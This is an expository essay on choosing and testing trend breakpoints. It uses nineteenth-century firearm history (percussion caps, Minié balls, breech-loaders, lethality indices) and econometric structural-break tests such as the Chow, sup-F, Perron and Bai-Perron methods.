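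An analyst could defend almost any decade from the 1820s to the 1880s as the breakpoint. Percussion ignition was spreading among private gun owners in the first decades of the century, which supports the 1820s. European armies adopted it in the 1830s. The Minié ball supports 1849 or the 1850s. The general switch to breech-loaders supports the late 1860s, after Prussia had used them to beat Denmark in 1864 and Austria in 1866. The spread of magazine rifles and smokeless powder supports the 1880s.

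The needle gun alone gives several possible breakpoint years. Prussia accepted it in 1841 but did not issue it to soldiers until 1848, and most other countries waited until the wars of the 1860s to follow. Once an army committed to a new weapon, it could switch quickly. Russia adopted a magazine rifle in 1891 and, according to Hariri and Wingender, had two million within five years.

If the date depended on invention alone, it could be centuries earlier. Henry VIII of England owned breech-loading guns, and some seventeenth-century repeaters fired 30 rounds without reloading, but only the rich could afford them. Reason attributes the later spread of such weapons largely to machine tools and interchangeable parts, which the US government began to promote in 1815. On this account, old ideas became cheap enough for ordinary soldiers in the nineteenth century, and new ones also appeared.

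The Historical Evaluation and Research Organization found that major advances in weapons came in bunches. One bunch, in the 1840s, included the new rifle bullet and an effective breech-loading rifle, and another, between 1883 and the mid-1890s, included the modern machine gun, the Mauser magazine rifle and smokeless powder. Both came after 1832, although the organization dates the first steps away from the flintlock to the 1830s. It suggests that the bunching reflects the timing of wars, because a major war is followed by about 15 years of tight budgets and a lack of interest in new weapons. Lienhard, however, denies in his radio talk for the University of Houston that wars alter the rate of invention at all.

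### What the inventions did to the small-arms index

The invention that best matches 1832 is the percussion cap, a small copper cup filled with explosive that the gun's hammer strikes to fire the main charge. It replaced the flint and the loose powder in an open pan, and made muskets much less likely to misfire, especially in the rain. But the small-arms index doesn't measure reliability. The cap also saved a step in loading and reduced the escape of gas, which may have raised the index a little but can hardly explain a lasting change in its growth rate.

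Range affects the index far more than rate of fire does. Effective range rose from 75 metres for the Brown Bess musket of 1722 to 270 metres for the Berdan rifle of 1870, which multiplies the index by 20 under model B's weights. The faster rate of fire multiplies it by only 1.4, and velocity and projectile mass both fell. Any sharp rise in the index during this period should therefore follow the spread of long-range rifles.

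Rifling, the spiral grooves that spin a bullet and steady its flight, was much older than the Minié ball. But a bullet tight enough to grip the grooves was slow to ram down the barrel, which Hariri and Wingender say made rifles impractical for ordinary soldiers. The Minié ball had a hollow base that expanded on firing, so it could slide down easily and still grip the grooves on its way out. By this measure, the natural date for the change for most infantrymen is the 1850s.

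Specialist troops had rifles earlier. The British Brunswick rifle, introduced in 1836, had sights for up to 300 yards (274 metres), according to a history of the rifle by Colonel E. C. Wilford. A sight setting is not the same as effective range, but the figure is close to the one Kott and colleagues give for the Berdan, 34 years later. The date of the increase in range can therefore shift by well over a decade, depending on whether the data include specialists' rifles or only ordinary infantry weapons.

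The later history also gives reason for doubt, because it looks more like a burst of invention followed by a slower period than a permanent move to a faster rate. After the box magazine of 1879, the next new type of small arm in Hariri and Wingender's list is the assault rifle of 1944. The list counts machine guns separately and leaves out small refinements, so the gap does not prove that rifles went 65 years without improving. But someone who fits only two straight lines to the data could mistake one pattern for the other.

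### Breech-loaders and rate of fire

AI Impacts, a research group that looks for sudden jumps in the history of technology, concluded that breech-loading rifles probably caused no discontinuity in rate of fire. Its *Effects of breech loading rifles on historic trends in firearm progress* (2020) puts both the Dreyse needle gun and the Ferguson, a British breech-loader of 1777, at about six rounds a minute. Well-trained British soldiers of the Ferguson's time could already fire about four with an ordinary musket, and some early revolvers were at least as fast as the breech-loaders.

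They describe this as an initial impression based mostly on Wikipedia, and they did not have enough data to plot a trend. Hariri and Wingender give a much larger advantage, three to five times the rate of contemporary muzzle-loaders. The choice of muzzle-loader explains some of the difference, since the same needle gun would be three times as fast as a muzzle-loader fired only twice a minute. Later breech-loaders with metallic cartridges were faster still. In tests that Reason cites, a practised soldier could fire the 1873 American Springfield 12 or 13 times a minute.

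With model B's weights, going from four to six rounds a minute raises the small-arms index by 17 per cent, equal to six or seven years of progress at the curve's 1841 pace. A fivefold increase would raise it by 87 per cent, or about 26 years of progress. Even the larger increase would be a jump in the index rather than a kink in its trend. AI Impacts found no jump, which doesn't rule out a kink but does remove one of the more obvious candidates for a dramatic event near 1832.

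### A second measure of firepower

Trevor Dupuy, the military historian who directed the 1964 Army study, developed an index of his own. It estimates how many soldiers a weapon could put out of action in an hour if they stood in the open, one to every square metre. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The Theoretical Lethality Index is useful for military history*, a legal blog post that opposes the use of the index in gun policy, gives the formula for hand-held weapons:

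lethality = rate of fire × reliability × range factor × accuracy × targets per strike × effect of a hit

The rate of fire is measured per hour of combat, and the range factor is 1 plus the square root of the effective range in kilometres. Reliability, accuracy and the effect of a hit can each be at most 1, and accuracy is a matter of judgement. For a rifle or musket, the number of targets per strike is always 1.

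A seventeenth-century musket scores 19, an eighteenth-century flintlock 43 and the American Springfield rifle of 1903 495. The index rises 11.5-fold from the flintlock to the Springfield. The published factors imply that rate of fire multiplies the score by about 2.8, range by 1.7, reliability and accuracy by 1.5 each, and the effect of a hit by 1.1. Range matters much less here than in the small-arms index because the square root reduces its effect. Reliability counts directly, so the index would reflect the improvement from the percussion cap.

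The scores are for broad types of weapon rather than exact years, but rough dates are enough for an illustration. If the musket is dated to 1625 and the flintlock to 1750, lethality doubled about every 106 years between those dates and about every 43 years from 1750 to 1903, which would be a clear acceleration. However, by The Volokh Conspiracy's reading, a chart in one of Dupuy's books shows smoothbore small arms reaching 100 before the middle of the eighteenth century, more than twice the flintlock's score in the table. With a score of 100 in 1750, the doubling time is about 52 years before that date and 66 years after it, a slowdown instead of an acceleration.

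Dupuy's factors again point to range for the middle of the nineteenth century. He gives a rifle of the early 1800s a range factor of 1.74. A rifle firing the new conical bullet, which he estimated could reach 2,000 metres, gets 2.41. This change alone raises lethality by 39 per cent, while the factor for the effect of a hit stays at 0.8. Dupuy thought that no other change in weapons had affected the battlefield as directly and immediately as the conical bullet. He dated this change to the 1850s, about two decades after the break in model E.

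## Choosing a breakpoint year without being guided by the data

Many years in the history of firearms are defensible breakpoints, so an analyst who tests one has to justify choosing it over the others without relying on the performance figures under test. Analysts usually take the year from another study, a famous episode, a mechanism with a known date, the look of the plot, or a least-squares search. These sources differ in how much the data can influence the choice and how easily an analyst can correct for that influence.

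### Where a year can come from

A breakpoint year is most likely to be independent of the data being tested if it comes from a study of other data. Lienhard's 1832 is therefore a better candidate than any year that Kott and colleagues could have found by searching the small-arms record. But they kept it partly because it suited firearms history. If his article had given 1650 instead, they might well have looked elsewhere. An analyst who uses a borrowed year only if it looks right has let the data being tested slightly influence the choice. This probably introduces much less bias than a search would, but nobody can calculate how much without knowing which other years would also have looked right.

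Breakpoint years taken from famous episodes are less independent of the data, partly because there are so many episodes to choose from. Christiano mentions three "big events" that could have changed the trend of US output after the Second World War: the tax cut of 1964, the oil shock of the early 1970s and the financial deregulation of the 1980s. He calculated the statistic for a break at 154 successive quarters and singled out five peaks, in 1950, 1965, 1973, 1980 and 1981. All five are significant at the 5 per cent level by the textbook test. An analyst who started from any of the three events would therefore have found a peak nearby that seemed to confirm the choice.

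An episode can also be important without changing a trend permanently. Ohanian and Kilian (1998), in *Is There a Trend Break in U.S. GNP?*, point out that researchers date breaks to wars and depressions on the assumption that these events had permanent effects, but standard economic theory implies large, temporary ones. The same doubt applies to weapons, since a war can speed up rearmament for a decade without changing the long-run growth rate.

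A dated mechanism is more specific than an episode because it includes a cause, the attribute it should change and the time of the change. The Minié ball should have raised the effective range of ordinary infantry once armies issued it in the 1850s. An analyst can take that date from records of what armies bought, without looking at performance figures. The prediction can also fail in more ways than a year alone can, because range might stay flat while another attribute rises. The weakness is that firearms offer many mechanisms to choose from. Someone who already knows that range rose steeply in mid-century will naturally prefer the Minié ball to the needle gun, and the choice then depends on the data.

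Picking a breakpoint year by looking at a plot is an informal search of the data. Christiano thought that an investigator looking at a graph of US output could reasonably suspect a jump around 1950, and his formal search selects the same date. An analyst who picks a year by eye cannot say how many years they considered or what would have counted as a bend, so nobody can work out the right threshold for the test. The safe course is to treat the year as if it came from a search of the whole record.

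A least-squares search chooses the break year entirely from the data, but it follows a written rule. A computer can therefore repeat it on thousands of artificial series without a break and record how large the best result tends to be by chance. The sup-F test is based on this idea. An explicit search is thus easier to correct for than an informal choice. Harvey and Leybourne (2013), in *Break Date Estimation for Models with Deterministic Structural Change*, describe least-squares search as the common method when fluctuations around a trend fade away, and study what to do when the analyst doesn't know whether they fade. Economists were debating whether such fluctuations fade when they began to disagree about break dates.

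### The dispute over 1929 and 1973

Let z be the distance between a series and its trend line, and suppose that each year's distance depends on the last:

z(t) = φ · z(t − 1) + new shock

If φ is 0.5, a shock of 8 shrinks to 4 after one year, 2 after two and 1 after three. The series keeps returning to its trend, so economists call it trend-stationary. If φ is exactly 1, the full shock of 8 is permanent, and the series has a unit root. The unit-root hypothesis is that φ equals 1. The simplest series with a unit root is a random walk with drift, which changes each year by an average rate plus a permanent shock.

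In 1982 Charles Nelson and Charles Plosser tested 14 long-run series for the US economy. *Unit Roots and Structural Breaks* (Byrne and Perman, 2006) reports that Nelson and Plosser could reject the unit-root hypothesis only for the unemployment rate. Many researchers concluded that shocks to an economy typically have permanent effects.

Perron (1989), in *The Great Crash, the Oil Price Shock, and the Unit Root Hypothesis*, showed that a single break can make a series look, in a standard test, as if it has a unit root, meaning that its shocks never fade. This happens because a series that drops to a lower path and stays there never returns to its old trend line. A longer record does not fix the problem. Perron therefore built tests that allow for one break at a given date. For the Nelson and Plosser series, he modeled the 1929 crash as a sudden change in level. For quarterly postwar national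 output, he modeled the 1973 oil shock as a change in slope. With these dates, he rejected the unit-root hypothesis for 11 of the 14 series and for quarterly output. In his interpretation, only the crash and the oil shock had lasting effects.

Three articles in the July 1992 issue of the *Journal of Business & Economic Statistics* disputed the dates, including the published version of Christiano's paper. In *Recursive and Sequential Tests of the Unit-Root and Trend-Break Hypotheses*, Banerjee, Lumsdaine and Stock (1992) accepted his argument that an analyst should treat the date as unknown, and applied it to historians' dates as well. Two other economists had compared the persistence of US output before the Depression and after the Second World War, and Banerjee and colleagues thought even this division arguably depended on the data.

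In their working paper *Further Evidence on the Great Crash, the Oil Price Shock*, Zivot and Andrews (1990) rejected the assumption that these two events were exogenous (determined outside the process under study). They described choosing a break date after looking at the data as data-mining. They ran a variant of Perron's test at each possible date, kept the date with the strongest evidence against a unit root, and judged the result by a threshold adjusted for searching across dates.

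Most of Perron's rejections then disappeared. Byrne and Perman give the counts for 13 series, leaving out unemployment, so Perron's 11 rejections become 10. The last row comes from a 1997 study by Robin Lumsdaine and David Papell, who allowed two breaks.

| Treatment of the break date | Unit root rejected, out of 13 series |
|---|---|
| One break, date given in advance | 10 |
| One break, date estimated, thresholds for very long series | 6 |
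| One break, date estimated, thresholds simulated for series of this length | 3 |
| Two breaks, both dates estimated | 5 |

The three series for which the rejection held were industrial production and national output with and without adjustment for inflation. Zivot and Andrews found stronger evidence against a unit root in these series than Perron had, so estimating the date does not weaken every result. The middle rows show that the date was only part of the problem, since half of the rejections that remained after estimating it depended on a threshold that is too lenient for short records.

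Christiano examined quarterly output, the series for which Perron had used 1973 as the break year. He first tested whether the trend had a break, using a statistic that allows both level and slope to change. The table gives the values this statistic must exceed for a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent. The threshold depends on whether shocks to output fade or last, and he simulated both cases.

| How the analyst chose the date | Threshold if shocks fade | Threshold if shocks last |
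|---|---|---|
| Textbook value, no correction | 3.1 | 3.1 |
| One date near the middle of the record, fixed in advance | 5.5 | 7.7 |
| Best date between 1973 and 1978 | 7.3 | 9.6 |
| Best date in the 1970s | 8.2 | 10.5 |
| Best date in the whole record | 10.2 | 12.7 |

The statistic for the second quarter of 1973 is 3.17, which is just above the textbook threshold but below all the others. The highest value in the record is 6.14, in the first quarter of 1950. Its textbook p-value is 0.3 per cent, but after allowing for a search of the whole record, the p-value is over 40 per cent if shocks fade and about 70 per cent if they last.

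Christiano then turned to Perron's own test. If the analyst had fixed 1973 as the break date in advance, a series with a unit root would give a result as strong as the actual one about 8 per cent of the time. That figure rises to between 15 and 20 per cent if the analyst had picked the best date between 1973 and 1978, and to 23 per cent for the best date in the 1970s. The data and the breakpoint are the same in all three cases, and only the assumed method of choosing the date differs.

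Banerjee and colleagues extended the question to seven countries. When they treated the break date as unknown, they could not reject a unit root for five of them, including the United States, where the best-fitting change of slope was in 1968 and was far from significant. Japan was the clearest exception. Its growth fell from 9.2 per cent a year before 1970 to 4.4 per cent afterwards, and the test detected the change without being given the year.

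They also found that the average growth rate had fallen in France, Germany and Italy, a result that holds even if shocks there never fade. For France and Italy, the search put the change in the second quarter of 1974, just after the oil shock. This is better evidence of a change around the oil shock than a test at 1974 alone, because the search could have produced another date.

Perron states in his 1989 abstract that his conclusion holds "if one is ready to postulate" that the crash and the slowdown did not come from the same process as ordinary fluctuations. Campbell and Perron (1991), in *Pitfalls and Opportunities*, defend this assumption by distinguishing regular shocks, which arrive every period, from rare "big shocks" that alter the trend. A researcher who wants to know whether regular shocks fade has to set the big ones aside first. Campbell and Perron present the single break as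 an approximation to a process in which big shocks occur randomly but rarely.

This is a good reason for treating 1929 differently from an ordinary recession, but it doesn't explain how a researcher knows which events were big. Researchers usually find out by looking at what output did afterwards. Banerjee and colleagues also preferred to think of trends as smooth with occasional large shocks, but they disliked treating those shocks as known in advance, since nobody could have predicted the changes in productivity or policy behind them.

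Perron re-examined his 1989 findings in *Further evidence on breaking trend functions in macroeconomic variables* (1997). Instead of fixing the break year, he treated it as unknown and considered several ways of choosing it.

Later critics found a fault in the estimated-date tests. Zivot and Andrews compare a unit-root series without a break to a trend-stationary series with one. A series with both a unit root and a break fits neither description, and the test may reject the unit root merely because of the break. Byrne and Perman report this objection from several authors, along with Perron's own point that such tests may lose power, the ability to reject a unit root when there is none. The tests may therefore reject too often or too rarely, so the count of three is not final either.

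The objectors were right that a break needs stronger evidence when the analyst chose the year with the outcome in mind than when the year was picked at random. But failing the stricter test does not prove that growth was steady. Christiano admits that his highest thresholds may be too conservative and miss real breaks, which is a good reason to narrow the choice of years before fitting a model.

### Counting the hidden choices

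The data can influence other choices besides the breakpoint year. An analyst of small arms also decides whether to fit a kink or a jump, which measure of performance to use, how to weight the attributes in a composite index and where to start the record. Each of these choices can be reasonable and still make a break more likely to appear.

With model B's weights, the logarithm of the small-arms index rises by 0.0105 a year between the Brown Bess musket of 1722 and the M27 rifle of 2008. How fast it rises before 1722 depends on which weapon starts the record.

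| First weapon in the record | Doubling time up to 1722 (years) | Doubling time after 1722 (years) | Growth rate after 1722, relative to before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longbow, 1180 | 103 | 29 | 3.6 times |
| Handgonne, 1350 | 48 | 29 | 1.7 times |
| Harquebus, 1455 | 67 | 29 | 2.3 times |

These comparisons use single weapons, and a line fitted to all 120 would change less. Still, leaving out bows because they are not firearms removes more than half of the apparent acceleration. A record that starts with the handgonne begins from an unusually low score and climbs quickly.

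Banerjee and colleagues also found that their break tests on national output were sensitive to details of the data. With German figures starting in 1950, the best-fitting change of slope fell in 1960 and was far from significant. When they used only the figures from a single source, which began in 1960, it moved to 1973 and was significant at the 10 per cent level. For France, they had smoothed over the second quarter of 1968, when a general strike cut output sharply. When they restored the original figure, one of their tests showed a clear break in the third quarter, which they dismissed as the effect of people going back to work.

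The choices multiply. Suppose an analyst of small arms would accept any of five years: 1832, 1841 for Prussia's acceptance of the needle gun, 1849 for the Minié ball, 1866 for the Prussian victory over Austria, or 1885 for smokeless powder. There are two forms of break, the kink and the jump. There might be four measures, such as the index with model B's weights, the index with model E's weights, Dupuy's lethality score and effective range alone. With the three starting weapons in the table, that gives

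5 × 2 × 4 × 3 = 120 analyses

If the 120 results were independent and small arms had no break, about six would pass a 5 per cent test by luck, and the chance of at least one passing would be 99.8 per cent. But the results overlap heavily because they use many of the same weapons, which makes at least one false alarm less likely. In Christiano's search of artificial series, 154 overlapping tests with corrected thresholds gave a false alarm about as often as 20 to 25 independent tests would. The small-arms analyses could overlap more or less than those tests did, but even ten independent tests would give at least one false alarm 40 per cent of the time.

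This problem arises even if an analyst doesn't run all 120. Someone who looks at the data, makes four sensible decisions and runs a single test may honestly report having tried only one model. But the false-alarm rate is still above 5 per cent if different random variation in the data would have led them to make different decisions.

### A protocol to write down before fitting

The remedy is to settle as much as possible before the first fit and put it in writing. Christiano asked for something close to this when he proposed that researchers present the rule by which they select a break date, as a function of all the observations. Anyone who wanted 1973 would then have to explain why the rule did not lead to 1950 or 1965. For a technology trend, the written plan should contain:

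1. the window of years in which the break may fall, and the source of that window
2. the form of the break, kink or jump
3. the measure of performance, any weights in it and the first year of the record
4. the expected size of the change, and how long it should last

For small arms, an analyst might choose the window from 1848 to 1870, based on army records of when ordinary infantry received rifles and breech-loaders. The analyst could model the break as a kink, or change in slope, since a one-time gain in performance would not alter the long-run trend. They could measure performance with an index weighted by a panel of firearms experts and begin the record with the first guns. They might then predict that the doubling time falls by at least half and stays at that lower level until 2000.

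Limiting the search to a window of candidate years does the most to preserve the test's power. In Christiano's case, if shocks fade, searching only six years lowers the threshold that the test statistic must exceed from 10.2 to 7.3. The window must be narrow enough to lower the threshold but wide enough to cover the uncertainty about when a new weapon took effect. It also needs a source, because an analyst could otherwise draw the window around a bend in the plot.

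Stating the expected size of the break guards against treating a trivial change as important. With enough data, a test can detect a fall in the doubling time from 30 years to 28, which hardly anyone would call a new era. Predicting how long the change will last helps to separate a lasting break from a burst of invention that later subsides. It also forces the analyst to consider a slowdown, which model E ruled out from the start.

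Where several series exist, the analyst can choose the year on one set and test it on another. David Card, Alexandre Mas and Jesse Rothstein did this in a 2008 study of tipping points in American cities, where a tipping point is the minority share at which white residents begin to leave a neighbourhood quickly. They located each city's tipping point using some of its neighbourhoods and tested for a sudden change there using the others. If a candidate point arose only by chance in the first group, a change is not expected at the same place in the second, so the test can use the ordinary threshold for a point fixed in advance.

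To apply the same method to technology, an analyst could split the 120 small arms at random, use 60 to choose the breakpoint year and test it on the other 60. This would protect against errors in the entries for individual weapons, but not against a temporary surge that affected all weapons of the 1850s, because both halves would contain it. The smaller sample would also make the margins of error about 1.4 times as wide.

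Splitting by technology is safer. The analyst might choose the year using data on naval guns or machine tools, then test it on infantry weapons. Kott's direct-fire study cannot serve as the second set for small arms, because the two overlap. Lienhard's 14 technologies are much closer to a proper first set. The small-arms model would have been a fair test of his date, 1832, if the analyst had committed to testing that year whatever firearms history looked like and had fixed the index weights beforehand.

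After the fit, the analyst should report every year tried, including those that failed. A chart of the test statistic for each possible year does this compactly. Christiano's chart for US output shows 1973 as one modest peak among several. The analyst should also report how the result varies with the other choices, such as the weights. If 110 of the 120 small-arms analyses show faster growth after the break, the exact year and weights hardly matter, but if only 15 do, the result probably depends on them.

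A written plan constrains a historical study less than an experiment, because the outcome is already known. Anyone who studies firearms knows that rifles improved enormously in the nineteenth century, and that knowledge will always influence the choice of a window around 1850. Analysts can partly address this by reporting the result against two thresholds, one for the declared window and one for a search of the whole record. If the break passes both, readers do not have to trust how the analyst chose the window.

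## Testing whether a break is real

Two separate lines always fit a record at least as well as one, so a test for a break has to check whether the fit improves more than it would by chance alone.

### A year fixed in advance

The Chow test, named after the economist Gregory Chow, needs three fitted lines: one through the whole record, one through the observations up to the breakpoint year and one through those after it. Zivot (2003), in *Lectures on Structural Change*, gives the formula

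F = [(SSR₁ − SSR₂) / k] / [SSR₂ / (n − 2k)]

SSR₁ is the sum of squared residuals for the single line, and SSR₂ is the total for the two separate lines. n is the number of observations, and k is the number of coefficients that may change at the break. If the lines don't have to meet, k is 2, because both the height and the slope may change.

The numerator of F is the improvement in fit per extra coefficient, and the denominator is the variance of the scatter around the two lines. Without a break, F averages about 1 because each extra coefficient removes only about one observation's worth of random scatter.

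Suppose a record has 40 observations, and the squared residuals add up to 10 for one line and 8 for two:

F = [(10 − 8) / 2] / [8 / 36] = 4.5

In series without a break, F exceeds about 3.3 only 5 per cent of the time and reaches 4.5 only 1.8 per cent of the time, so the example passes the test at the 5 per cent level.

A kink adds one coefficient instead of two, so the analyst divides the improvement by 1 and the remaining sum of squares by n − 3. The threshold for 40 observations is then about 4.1. Both versions assume that the residuals are independent and have the same spread before and after the break.

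### A searched year

In 1960 the economist Richard Quandt proposed computing the statistic at every candidate year and keeping the largest value, a method now called the sup-F test. Searching many years makes a large value more likely by chance, so the test needs a higher threshold than a test of a single year chosen in advance. Donald Andrews published general thresholds in 1993.

Andrews's table applies to F multiplied by k, the number of coefficients tested, so the analyst has to double the example's F of 4.5 to 9.0 before looking it up. The corrected table in *Tests for Parameter Instability and Structural Change with Unknown Change Point* (Andrews, 2003) gives thresholds of 11.72 at the 5 per cent level and 10.00 at the 10 per cent level for two coefficients and a search of the middle 70 per cent of the record. The example therefore fails at both levels if the analyst searched for the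 breakpoint year.

Forgetting to multiply F by k is an easy mistake, and it can make a significant break look insignificant. With k = 2, an F of 7 becomes 14.0, which exceeds the critical value of 11.72, while the unmultiplied 7 falls below it.

The search leaves out the ends of the record because a line fitted to very few observations is unreliable. A line through two points fits them perfectly, and with three or four points a single unusual device can change its slope sharply. The statistic therefore becomes erratic near the ends, and a search for its largest value would tend to select a break there. The usual rule excludes 15 per cent of the observations at each end. With 40 observations, the search covers breaks from just after the 6th observation to just after the 34th. With 120 weapons, the rule excludes the first 18 and the last 18, however many years those cover.

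Thresholds rise as the search covers a wider range of years. The table below gives them for two coefficients at the 5 per cent level. The middle column comes from Andrews and assumes explanatory variables without a trend. The last column is for a straight line in time. Its values come from *Testing for Multiple Structural Changes with Non-Homogeneous Regressors* (Kurozumi, 2014), except the one for a single year, which is the ordinary threshold.

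| Part of the record searched | Threshold without a trend | Threshold for a line in time |
|---|---|---|
| One year, fixed in advance | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| Middle 10 per cent | 8.3 | not tabulated |
| Middle 40 per cent | 10.3 | not tabulated |
| Middle 70 per cent | 11.7 | 12.8 |
| Middle 80 per cent | 12.2 | 13.3 |
| Middle 90 per cent | 12.8 | 13.7 |

The example's 9.0 would pass in a regression without a trend if the analyst had committed in advance to searching only the middle tenth of the record.

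Trimming prevents the test from considering a recent break, which is often the one that matters most to a forecaster. *End‐of‐Sample Instability Tests* (Andrews, 2003) offers a test for this case, which works even when the suspected change covers a single observation. As Hansen explains it, the analyst measures how far the last few observations stray from the fitted model, then does the same for every earlier run of equal length. The p-value is the share of earlier runs that stray at least as far. With 35 earlier observations and a suspect final 5, there are only 31 runs to compare, so the p-value moves in steps of about 3 percentage points.

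### Straight lines in time and lingering shocks

The thresholds in the middle column are too low for growth curves. They were derived for explanatory variables that behave the same way throughout the record, but a growth curve's only explanatory variable is the calendar year, which always rises. Vogelsang (1997), in *Wald-Type Tests for Detecting Breaks in the Trend Function*, extended the sup tests to trends. Kurozumi treats Vogelsang's model as a special case of his own, and Kurozumi's threshold of 12.8 is the right one for two lines that need not meet. The example's 9.0 is below both that threshold and his 10 per cent threshold of 11.07.

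A search for a kink needs a smaller correction. Moving a kink by a year or two hardly changes the fitted curve, so searching 30 neighbouring years amounts to only a few separate attempts. *Testing for Breaks in Trends with an Application to Fertility* (Doornik, 2022) gives an approximation for the 5 per cent threshold. For a long series, it is about 6.4 when searching the middle 80 per cent, compared with 3.8 for a kink at a fixed year.

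Lingering shocks are a more serious problem than the trend. Designers copy successful weapons, so a good family of rifles may stay above the trend line for decades. If half of each observation's distance from the line carries over to the next, the true variance of the estimated coefficients in a long series is about three times what the ordinary formula gives, which makes the break statistic about three times too large.

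Doornik simulated this case with series of 100 observations and no break. At a nominal 5 per cent level, the uncorrected sup-F test wrongly found a break in 41 per cent of the series when it allowed only a kink, and in 56 per cent when it also allowed a jump. When each observation kept nine-tenths of the previous observation's distance from the trend, the rates were 91 per cent and nearly 100 per cent.

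Pierre Perron and Tomoyoshi Yabu published a test in 2009 for analysts who don't know whether shocks fade or last. For each candidate year, the analyst takes these steps:

1. Fit the trend with a break in that year, and estimate what fraction of each residual carries over to the next.
2. Correct the estimate upwards, because short series make shocks look less persistent than they are.
3. If the result is close to 1, set it to exactly 1. With 100 observations, "close" means above 0.9.
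4. Subtract that fraction of the previous value from every observation, which leaves roughly independent shocks, and calculate the break statistic from the transformed data.

The analyst then averages the statistics for all the years, giving the largest statistics the most weight. Casini and Perron explain that this average has nearly the same threshold whether shocks fade or last, so the analyst need not decide which case applies. In Doornik's simulations, the false-alarm rate at a nominal 5 per cent was 2 to 9 per cent for a kink, and 7 to 14 per cent when a jump was also possible.

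The published results for small arms allow only a rough calculation. Kott and colleagues report an R-squared of 0.942 for a single exponential and 0.961 for two exponentials that change in 1832. If both figures described the same index, F would be about 28. Twice F would be about 57, far above 12.8, the threshold when the break year is chosen by searching the data. But each model has its own index, so the true statistic could be much lower. The margin is still wide enough to make constant growth over the 800 years unlikely. Lingering shocks could explain it only if each weapon kept more than about 60 per cent of the previous one's distance from the line. However, growth that sped up gradually would also make the single exponential fail the test, so a failure does not establish 1832 as the break year.

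### Simulating a record without a break

An analyst with a computer can do without published thresholds and work out one for the record at hand. The procedure is the same as the one Christiano used to measure false alarms in US output:

1. Fit the model without a break, here a single straight line on the log scale, and note the spread of the residuals and how much of each one carries over to the next.
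2. Search the real record for its best breakpoint year and write down the largest F.
3. Create an artificial record with the same dates by adding random residuals of the same kind to the fitted line.
4. Search the artificial record in exactly the same way, with the same trimming and the same form of break, and write down its largest F.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 several thousand times.
6. Count the artificial records whose largest F is at least as high as the real one. Their share is the p-value.

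With 1,000 artificial records, a p-value near 5 per cent has a standard error of about 0.7 percentage points, so a result of 4.6 per cent cannot be reliably distinguished from 5 per cent without more repetitions. The main advantage of simulation is that it reproduces the peculiarities of the record. If the real data have 10 weapons from one decade and none from the next, so do the artificial data. The analyst also needs no special table for a restricted window, because they can search the same window in each artificial record.

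In 2000, Hansen developed a variant called the fixed regressor bootstrap. It keeps the actual explanatory variables and replaces the outcome with random numbers whose spread at each date matches the size of the actual residual. The artificial data are therefore noisier at the same dates as the real data. They also keep the real calendar years, so the method is suitable for a straight-line trend over time.

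The correction can be large. In Hansen's US GDP example, which has seven coefficients, the largest statistic was 27, just above the published 1 per cent threshold of 26.72, with a p-value of 0.8 per cent. The bootstrap raised the p-value to 10.6 per cent. Hansen concludes that the published thresholds give far too many false alarms in small samples. A limitation of his method is that it requires residuals that don't carry over from one period to the next.

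Every simulation depends on the model in step 1. If the real record follows a smooth curve or drifts at random, artificial records built around a straight line will make it look more unusual than it is. The analyst also has to repeat any other choice that the data influenced for each artificial record. For small arms this would mean refitting the index weights each time, which requires artificial velocities, ranges and rates of fire.

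### Placebo years and shuffled residuals

A placebo year is a year when the analyst has no reason to expect a break. If the Chow test gives a strong result at 1832 and equally strong results at the placebo years 1700 and 1780, the results reflect a feature of the whole record rather than the effect of the percussion cap.

A Chow test can easily be significant at the wrong date even when the series has a real break. Zivot simulated 200 observations whose level shifts after the 100th. The Chow statistic is 377 at the true date, but it is also 13.0 at the 50th observation and 11.2 at the 150th, where nothing happened, and the 5 per cent threshold is only about 3. A significant test at a famous year therefore shows only that one line does not fit the whole series. To support that year, the analyst has to show that a break there fits the data clearly better than a break in other years.

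For small arms, a placebo year allows a useful comparison with model B, the smooth curve that Kott and colleagues preferred. If weapons had followed that curve exactly and appeared at regular intervals from 1200 to 2015, two lines that change in 1832 would remove 72 per cent of the single line's squared residuals. Changing at the placebo year of 1607, the midpoint, would remove 94 per cent. If a break in 1832 fits the real data better than one in 1607, the data contain something that the smooth curve doesn't explain. If 1607 fits better, model E's good fit has little to do with its break year.

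A year's rank among the placebo years is not a proper p-value. If 1832 has the highest statistic of 29 candidates, its rank is one in 29, or 3.4 per cent, but neighbouring years share nearly all their data, so the 29 results are far from independent.

A permutation test avoids this problem by shuffling the residuals and leaving the list of years unchanged. Hyune-Ju Kim and three colleagues published one for cancer rates in 2000, and the US National Cancer Institute uses it in its Joinpoint software. A joinpoint is a kink. The software usually works with the logarithm of the rate, so its model has the same form as a piecewise exponential whose segments meet.

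To test for a single kink, the analyst fits one straight line and calculates the residuals. The analyst then shuffles the residuals at random among the years, adds them back to the line and searches the new series for its best kink, repeating this several thousand times. The p-value is the share of shuffled series in which the best kink improves the fit at least as much as it does in the real data.

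Unlike the simulation above, this method uses the real residuals, so the shuffled series keep the large residuals of a few weapons that lie far from the line. Random numbers from a normal distribution would rarely include such outliers. But shuffling breaks up any long runs of residuals above or below the line. If those runs come from lingering shocks, the shuffled series will wrongly lack them, and the test will find too many kinks.

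### More than one break

A test for one break can miss a burst of progress. Suppose small arms improved slowly until 1840, quickly until 1890, and then at the old slow rate again. No single breakpoint separates the fast growth from the slow, so the test statistic may stay low at every year. Casini and Perron say that a single-break test has difficulty detecting this pattern, in which the first and third periods are alike.

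In 1998, Jushan Bai and Pierre Perron developed the standard procedure for finding several breaks. Like the search for a single year, it uses least squares, but trying every combination of dates quickly becomes impractical. With 120 weapons there are 273,819 ways to place three breaks, before any trimming. Bai and Perron's algorithm instead fits a line to each of the 7,260 possible stretches of consecutive observations, then finds the combination of stretches that gives the best overall fit.

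The analyst must next decide how many breaks to keep. One method starts with none and adds them one at a time. After finding the best single break, the analyst tests the parts on either side for another, and continues until the tests find no more breaks. This method can stop too soon because the first test may miss both breaks in a burst. Casini and Perron recommend beginning with a "double maximum" test, which takes the largest result from tests for one break, two breaks and so on, up to a chosen limit. If it finds any instability, the step-by-step tests can start from one break or more.

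Allowing for several breaks raises the threshold only slightly. For a linear time trend with 15 per cent trimming, Kurozumi gives a threshold of 13.85 for a double maximum test that allows up to three breaks, compared with 12.80 for a single-break test. His version scales the statistics to make them comparable across different numbers of breaks.

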